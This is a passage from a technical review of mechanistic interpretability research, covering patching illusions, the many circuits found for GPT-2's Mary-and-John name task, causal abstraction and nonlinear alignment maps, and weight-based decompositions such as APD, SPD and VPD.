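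The circles refute the strong version if a feature must have one dimension. Engels and colleagues avoid this by allowing features to have several dimensions. They still treat an activation as a sum of a few features out of many.

A harder objection is that a network can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may rank one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, without any part of the program storing the reason. In the months question, the sum 14 is explicit, since researchers can read it and overwrite it. But Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and there may be no direction that stands for "subtract 12".

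Even an explicit variable, such as a program's loop counter, may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, and "characters remaining" is close to being a loop counter. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only by testing them on artificial text. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on other models, reports that automatic labels often miss what such features do. Naming a feature can also postpone explaining it. For example, knowing that a model has a latent for Arabic doesn't tell us whether it recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

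These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could easily be false, but they don't establish how much of a real network it leaves out. They matter most for the proposal to check safety by listing features, because a list can reveal that a network represents something dangerous but can't rule out that the network will do something dangerous by tacit means.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "feature". It can mean a basic variable of the algorithm that a network runs, or any property of the input whose representation can be changed with a sensible effect on the output. In theoretical work such as the toy model of superposition, features are the items that the experimenter puts into the data. The circle of months in the Llama models is a feature in the second sense, because moving a month around it changes the answer. It is not a feature of the addition step in the first sense, because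 it is not one of the variables in the addition.

Correct explanations can also divide the same behaviour into coarser or finer cases. We could explain the 49 weekday questions by listing each one with its answer, by grouping them under the seven possible answers, or by naming two variables, the day and the number. All three explanations fit the 49 questions, but only the third lets us predict what should happen with "nine days from Monday".

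### Waking a dormant pathway

Much of the evidence for directions and planes comes from patching them, and a patch can change the output by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

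Only h₃ carries the signal to the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. If h₂ were nonzero, it would affect the output. Suppose the input is 1. Patching in the activation from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h₃ would give. This happens because the patch turns part of the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, into a nonzero h₂.

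Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, who the model should say is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, patching the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They called such results illusions, but they also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that passed the same check.

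Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the check to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the small network. Without the part that cannot affect the output, h₃ loses 80 per cent of its effect, so the check would reject it too. The misleading direction loses only 60 per cent. If what is left of each direction is first rescaled to length 1, both keep their full effect. Neither version of the check can separate h₃ from the misleading direction in this network.

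Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components may contribute to one answer. Both points are fair, but neither explains why part of a layer should have a larger effect than the whole layer.

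Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain this in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network the sum is exact: patching h₃ raises the output by 4, patching along h₁ + h₂ raises it by 4, and patching along h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. A method that selects for large effects will tend to find such parts. In one task with film reviews, a direction trained by DAS moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input, rather than to make the new answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess.

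This weakens any argument that relies only on the size of a trained patch's effect. The weekday plane is fairly safe from this objection, since Engels and colleagues fitted it to the positions of the activations and not to the effect of patching. Patching the plane also had no more effect than patching the whole layer. Feucht and colleagues did train their subspaces with the kind of objective that inflates effects. Their better evidence is that the copied sums gave specific, predictable answers in a different task, and that removing 28 neurons damaged the arithmetic without any patch.

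### Testing directions, planes and curves

The question test resolves an apparent conflict between two of these studies, because they answer different questions. Engels and colleagues showed how the model stores the starting day, and Feucht and colleagues showed how it adds. The circle can be the right unit for explaining the storage even if it is the wrong unit for explaining the addition.

The choice between a ring and seven points is substantive by the intervention test, because the two predict different results for pushing an activation halfway to the next day. The choice between a line and a curve for the character count is also substantive. If the count were a single direction, moving an activation along it would be enough to imitate any other count. But if the count lies on a curve, a straight push soon takes the activation off the curve, and the attention heads that compare the count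 with the line width should stop working properly.

The choice between describing the count by ten features or by one curve is closer to a convention. Each point on the curve corresponds to certain strengths of neighbouring features, so an intervention in one description has a near equivalent in the other. The descriptions may differ for roughly characters 20 to 45, where the dictionary has three latents. One responds more strongly on wide lines and another at counts close to the line's end, and the curve averages over these differences. One could take the activation for character 30 from wide lines, put it into a narrow line at the same count, and see whether the predicted line break moves. If it does, the curve leaves out something that the model uses.

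In the small network, the dispute over the dormant pathway is largely a matter of convention. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, and the nonlinearity means those axes are not interchangeable.

Researchers can now compute the curve for the character count without a dictionary, by averaging activations for each count. This weakens the objection that both curves fail the independence test because researchers used dictionaries to discover them. The dictionary only helped researchers find the character-count curve, unlike the genotypes, which the gene-level account of the sickle-cell gene needed for its numbers. Computing the curve still requires someone to label each token with its character count, and for most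 of what a language model represents, nobody knows which labels to use.

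## How many circuits explain one behaviour

Makelov and colleagues tested single directions on sentences about Mary and John that come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an earlier attempt to explain a whole behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for every attention head that helps GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They proposed a circuit that follows a simple rule: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Researchers have since found many other circuits for the same task, and they disagree about whether any of them is the right one.

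### The heads that find "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Over 100,000 sentences in which the model had to choose between two names, such as "Mary" and "John", it scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They tested one head at a time, replacing only the signal that went from that head to the output without passing through another head. They took the replacement from the same head's signal on a sentence about three unrelated people. If the lead changed, they added the head to the circuit. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced these heads, repeating this until they had 26 heads of seven kinds.

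| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" ("went") as following a "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by another route, using the mark on "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
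| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | Do the name movers' job when an experimenter removes them |

The circuit helped to predict a mistake. The model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, so a second mention of Mary should make errors more likely. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John. However, the circuit leaves out the MLP layers, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first.

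When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, they were surprised that the lead fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They identified the eight most influential backup heads. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names or mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

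Backup heads make it difficult to say when a circuit is complete. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's lead for the correct answer when every head outside it was replaced by an average, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. If a network contains two separate routes to an answer and needs only one, either route alone passes a test of faithfulness.

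Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. When they chose the heads at random or by kind, the 26-head circuit behaved like the model. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 points apart, so the circuit lacks something the model uses.

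### One circuit, many scores

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with their average outputs over sentences with three different names. They kept each head of the circuit only at the words where it was supposed to act. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices on the same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

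| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert a head's output from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not reliably when removing connections |
| Ignore which words each head is supposed to act on | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single sentences | Much higher |

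The last change is purely arithmetic. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 points on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's leads on the same sentences are 3 and 1. The circuit's total is 89 per cent of the model's total, but the average of the two percentages (75 and 200) is 138. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words. The version of the test that best fits this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in their circuit had they seen such a score, and might have arrived at a different circuit.

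Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each point in a text, it computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. This connection belongs to the circuit if its signal is replaced with zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is replaced with the signal from another text, which is identical. Miller and colleagues tested three search methods, and all three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by the kind of replacement the methods themselves used.

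The same applies to GPT-2. If researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, as in the circuits for "is" and "are", the circuit has to explain only which name the model chooses. If they use zeros instead, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name, so the two scores measure different things.

### Circuits with almost nothing in common

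In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found many circuits even with the test fixed. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the Mary-and-John task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised reuse of connections already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name higher every time, but they shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of the connections found in either. Only 11 connections were common to a set of 20 circuits.

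Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has no single mechanism for the task. They argue that their circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But their results make it hard to regard the two circuits as independent. Removing either circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the first circuit leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place, so the second should have kept working if it were independent. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are very important, or the remaining connections interfere with one another once some are missing.

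They also found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as one of two negative name movers, because it lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model.

The head probably behaves differently when it is alone. The three connections determine what it copies but not where it attends, so it should attend equally to every earlier word and lower a name's score each time that name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This is an inference from the two papers, but the sentences with an extra "Mary" could test it. Both names occur twice in those sentences, so the three connections should do no better than chance. The full model still preferred "Mary" in 77 per cent of them.

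A simpler reason there can be many circuits is that contributions to the output add up. Suppose ten parts of a model each add 0.4 to the lead of "Mary". Any one of them puts "Mary" ahead, so there are ten circuits with perfect accuracy and no overlap, but it takes all ten to produce the model's lead of 4. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result, that when there are very many connections, different subsets of them can produce nearly the same total.

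A stricter standard reduces the variety of circuits found. In one set of searches, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Some of the variety comes from the search itself. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from a standard method just by changing the order in which it considered the heads of a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of this instability to importance scores that vary between inputs, because a cut-off turns small differences in score into different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose circuits are equally faithful and usually vary less when researchers draw new sentences of the same type.

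What looks like one behaviour may also be several. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence about one person giving something to another. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the sentence named the giver first or second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on other variants of the same task. The two circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs.

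Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy text, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 circuits, some from common tokens and some from rare ones. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance.

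Such a result could mean that the tests were too crude to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then removed components to confirm that each rule relied on its own set. Their method correctly detected two mechanisms. Their conclusion for the copying task covers only connections between whole heads and MLPs, so rare and common tokens could still involve different features within a component.

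### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

The researchers searched all the possible subnetworks for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate (such as AND or OR) by dividing its range of activations into values that count as 0 and as 1. A reading was valid if the gates in each layer determined those in the next. The circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

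Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Their search produced 56 such formulas up to a fixed level of complexity. They tested two of them, looking for groups of neurons that could compute each formula's intermediate steps. To check a possible match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and compared the network's output with the formula's prediction. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

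Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

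A network built by hand shows how one neuron can have several valid readings. Its first layer has two neurons, u = a + 2b and v = 2a + b. The rest of the network computes

y = (s − 2·ReLU(s − 3)) / 3, where s = u + v.

| Inputs a, b | u | v | s | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If every value of u above 0 counts as 1, u is "a OR b". If only 3 counts as 1, u is "a AND b". If 2 and 3 count as 1, u is b. The same thresholds make v "a OR b", "a AND b" or a. Three combinations fit all four rows: u as OR with v as AND, u as AND with v as OR, and u as b with v as a.

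These readings agree on every ordinary input but not when one patches the neurons with values from different inputs.

| Patched values | Actual output | u OR, v AND | u AND, v OR | u is b, v is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 3, v = 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u = 2, v = 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we round the output to 0 or 1, each patch contradicts one reading, and together the patches rule out all three. The later neurons depend only on the sum u + v, which is three times the number of inputs that are 1, so the right unit of analysis in this network is the direction u + v. The three readings looked equally good because the first test used only ordinary inputs.

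This weakens the case for taking all 45,543 explanations seriously, because the first method did not test them with patches. The 159 placements did pass such a test, so this does not rule them out. Some of them could be true together, although Méloux and colleagues treat different placements of the same algorithm as conflicting explanations. For example, if one neuron passes a gate's value to another, both carry it, at different stages. The count doesn't show how many of the 159 are compatible in this way.

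### Aligning an algorithm with a network

The test with patches comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. According to this theory, an algorithm describes a network correctly if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's states in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

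For the Mary-and-John task, an algorithm might have one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. In the original sentence its value is "second", so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". If we overwrite the value with "first", taken from another sentence, the algorithm outputs "John". To test the network, we replace the corresponding part of its activation with the same part from its run on the other sentence, and check whether it also outputs "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

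The result depends on which part of the activation corresponds to the variable. An alignment map specifies this by rewriting the activation in new coordinates and assigning some of them to the variable. The map has to be reversible so that one can swap those coordinates and convert the result back into an activation. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed patches in GPT-2, usually rotates the axes, so each variable occupies a linear subspace. But the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear maps.

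Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on these maps, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

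The proof works because a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Suppose the original sentence produces activation p, which the map labels "sentence 1, giver second". No real sentence has the label "sentence 1, giver first", so the map can assign that label to any unused activation q that makes the network answer "John". Swapping the variable then turns p into q, and the output changes as the algorithm predicts, even if the network does not represent the order of the names.

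Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. With a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random. In the 410-million-parameter model, alignment was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. When the map was a rotation, alignment stayed low at first and then rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

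### Narrower maps, further criteria, several answers

One response is to allow only linear maps. This looks reasonable because rotations tracked what the Pythia models had learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But a method that assumes linear representations can't be used to test whether a network has them, and Sutter and colleagues admit they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

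*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Some tasks needed more flexible maps than rotations, and the extra flexibility made such false findings more likely.

Testing a map on new material is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, the alignment did not hold. A map that matched how the network represents the order of the names should have worked for new names too. Such a test is not a complete safeguard, because some of their maps generalised to new examples of the kind they were trained on, even in random networks.

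Researchers could also require more of a circuit than faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still left many circuits, and it is unclear why one extra neuron should rule out an otherwise good explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should recur across examples of one task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. Circuits of whole heads and MLPs recurred within a task but did not differ between tasks, and the reverse was true of circuits of neurons.

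Another option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same results. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. The comparison fits descriptions that predict the same result for every intervention, but the three readings of u and v make different predictions when one patches them.

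### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

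The article proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions it should answer (for example, the effect of patching each head), which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error and how much the explanation changes with different data or random seeds.

They would also apply the same method to networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Twenty copies can be enough, because a trained network that was no different from them would have only a 1 in 21 (4.8 per cent) chance of scoring highest. Sutter's flexible maps would fail this test on the Mary-and-John task, because they align just as well with untrained models.

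If several explanations fit equally well, the article recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It distinguishes two causes. If the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the data, the remedy is to restrict them. If the network itself contains several routes to the same output, as with backup heads, the remedy is to use more varied interventions. Asking fewer questions never rules out any of the explanations, because one that answers all the questions exactly also answers any subset of them.

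Researchers who take this approach can still believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, though they still need evidence that rules out the others. But the approach lets them choose the questions, and their choice can favour the explanation they prefer. The article recommends disclosing the choice, which lets readers notice the problem but doesn't solve it.

### What the number of circuits can prove

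Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the surplus connections in their circuits to spandrels, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for by-products of evolution. We can also borrow the tests from evolutionary biology's units-of-selection debate, although these studies do not use them.

The question test explains why Wang and colleagues could find two equally faithful circuits, one with backup heads and one without. The smaller circuit reasonably explains what mainly selects the name in the intact model, but the larger one is needed to predict what happens when the name movers fail. If someone removes the name movers and the model still predicts "Mary", that result does not refute the smaller circuit as an account of the intact model.

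Most of the other choices are substantive by the intervention test. Two circuits that both output "Mary" on every test sentence can still differ in their predictions of how far "Mary" leads the alternatives, which answer is given when Mary's name occurs twice, or what removing a head does. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the case closest to a conventional choice, in which exchanging internal activations between common and rare tokens gave no reliable sign of different computations. Their evidence covers only the interventions they tried, whereas algebra covers every intervention in the rotated linear network.

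A flexible alignment map fails the independence test. In an untrained Pythia model, the weights contain no information about who gave the drink, so all the task information comes from the map, which learned it from the algorithm's answers. Average activations also give a circuit some task information, though less, and replacing them with zeros shows how much.

Sometimes no single circuit is the right explanation, but that doesn't make the choice of explanation a matter of convention. Suppose two identical neurons each send a signal, and the output needs only one of them. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. A circuit with only the first neuron is as simple and faithful as one with only the second, so neither criterion can decide between them. The correct explanation is that either neuron is enough, and a search that must return one minimal circuit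 cannot find it.

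## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

The circuits for the Mary-and-John task are made of heads, MLPs and connections that the architecture defines. Researchers can instead look for the parts in the trained weights. They split the weights into several sets that add up to the original, and try to make each set implement a single mechanism.

They do this because activations alone do not explain the computation that produced them, as the interpretability company Goodfire points out. If a calculator's memory holds 6, 8 and then 14, we still don't know whether it added the first two numbers or looked up the answer in a table.

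Working with weights might also prevent features from splitting. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can imitate it with 1,000 latents or with 100,000, and the larger dictionary can use fewer latents at a time. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that pieces of the weights are more constrained because they must add up to the matrix, so anything added in a new piece must be subtracted from the others.

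### Splitting the three-feature network

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components that add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it reads from its input, which equals the number it writes to its output.

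The toy network with three features in two dimensions illustrates these requirements. Its matrix W has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and each column is the direction of one feature. We can split W into three matrices that each keep one column and are zero elsewhere, or into two matrices that each keep one row. In both cases the matrices add up to W, and each has rank one.

The two sets differ in how many pieces an input needs. Suppose only the second feature is active, with the value 1. The full network gets the readings −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, 1 and 0. The second column alone gives the same output. Keeping part of the other columns changes nothing, because they only add negative readings, which the ReLU removes. With the rows, both pieces are needed, because the first alone gives 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second alone gives 0, 0.75 and 0. The requirement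 to use few components therefore favours the columns.

APD finds components by training. For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. In a network with five features in two dimensions, the learned components pointed almost exactly along the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. In a second network, with 40 features in ten dimensions, the average was 0.996. The components were about 11 per cent too short in the first network and 7 per cent too short in the second. Standard matrix factorisation could not have found these components, because it returns at most two pieces for the first network and ten for the second.

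A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if those for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers. On a network with weights set by hand, APD was so hard to tune that the researchers reported one favourable run out of many.

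### Random and worst-case deletions

APD is too computationally demanding for language models because every component can be as large as the whole network. The user must also specify in advance how many components an input typically uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes both obstacles. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains small networks to predict the causal importance of each one on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the output still has to match the original. A subcomponent therefore stays intact if g is 1 and may lose any fraction of itself if g is 0. A penalty on g pushes SPD to treat as many subcomponents as possible as unnecessary.

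SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy models used to test APD and in two harder ones, and it avoided the shrinkage. However, it splits a mechanism that needs more than one rank or layer into several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues already knew the groups in the toy models.

The random fractions are meant to detect components that cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting only one would change the score by 5, but deleting both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unnecessary components at once would miss them. Without the random fractions, one could even create a separate component for every input that produces the right output by itself, then add a last component to correct the sum. This would be a lookup table, like the flexible alignment maps that worked on untrained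 models.

Random fractions seldom include the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues (2026) therefore also searched for the fractions that change the output most. They called this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

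VPD used about the same number of subcomponents whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the feature splitting seen in learned dictionaries, at least with its penalties held fixed. Most subcomponents for deciding where to attend had weight in every head of their layer. The researchers traced several behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, to subcomponents working across heads. Explaining this model head by head would split up such mechanisms.

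The decomposition still only roughly reproduces the model. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached a loss in that range after about a tenth of its training.

### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The VPD paper searched for the subcomponents responsible for this prediction and found a set of 6 without worst-case deletions and a set of 150 with them.

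| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest deleted | With random fractions of the rest | With the worst fractions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next word, and the other responds to "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely. They are not arbitrary, because deleting one of them from the full model makes "his" the top prediction. They also work on "The lady lost", but they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so they leave out whatever favours other words.

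The researchers conclude that the small set misrepresents the computation, and that the same is probably true of many circuits that others have found by masking. They are right about the small set if the aim is to explain the probability of 0.586. Their claim about other circuits is harder to judge, because worst-case deletions put the network into states it never enters by itself. Two components that cancel each other would both belong in the larger set, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged.

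Complete resistance to such deletions is also not a sensible goal, because the researchers accept that even with a good decomposition, a thorough search can combine small amounts of noise from unused components until the output changes. Their own decomposition is far from completely resistant. The divergence between its predictions and the model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions and 40 after 320 steps. They have no principle for choosing the number of steps, and that choice affects how many subcomponents the explanation contains.

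Another check is to edit the weights and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The researchers chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents.

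### Connections that do nothing useful

After finding the right parts, we still have to work out which connections between them matter. In the three-feature network, the weights from inputs to outputs are the entries of WᵀW, which are 1 from each feature to itself and −0.5 from each feature to the other two. The −0.5 weights are only interference between directions that have to share a plane, and they never improve the output. Someone reading them might mistakenly think that the network has learned to let each feature suppress the others.

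Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They drew attribution graphs for single prompts, instead of reading circuits directly from the weights, mainly to avoid them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found examples in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues described the model's MLP with transcoder features, then multiplied the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This produced 331 million virtual weights, each giving the direct effect of one of these elements on another.

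In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" increases the output score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' directions have to overlap.

Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. For a direct weight w from one token to the score of a possible next token with probability p, effectiveness is the average over the training text of

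½ · w² · p(1 − p),

counted as zero wherever the first token is absent. Suppose a weight of 4 favours a next token whose probability is 0.00001. The formula gives 0.00008. A weight of 1 that favours a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105, over a thousand times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it always favours something that the rest of the model makes very unlikely. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and what little effect it had was harmful.

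The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Size was a poor guide, although it sometimes worked. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text favoured parts of Chinese characters.

Even a weight that is not harmful can mislead when read alone. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which would suggest that it depends on position. A second path, through attention, almost exactly cancels these inputs. The weights that matter most are a weakly positive one from line breaks and strongly negative ones from other white space, so the feature needs a much stronger signal from attention to become active on other white space than on a line break.

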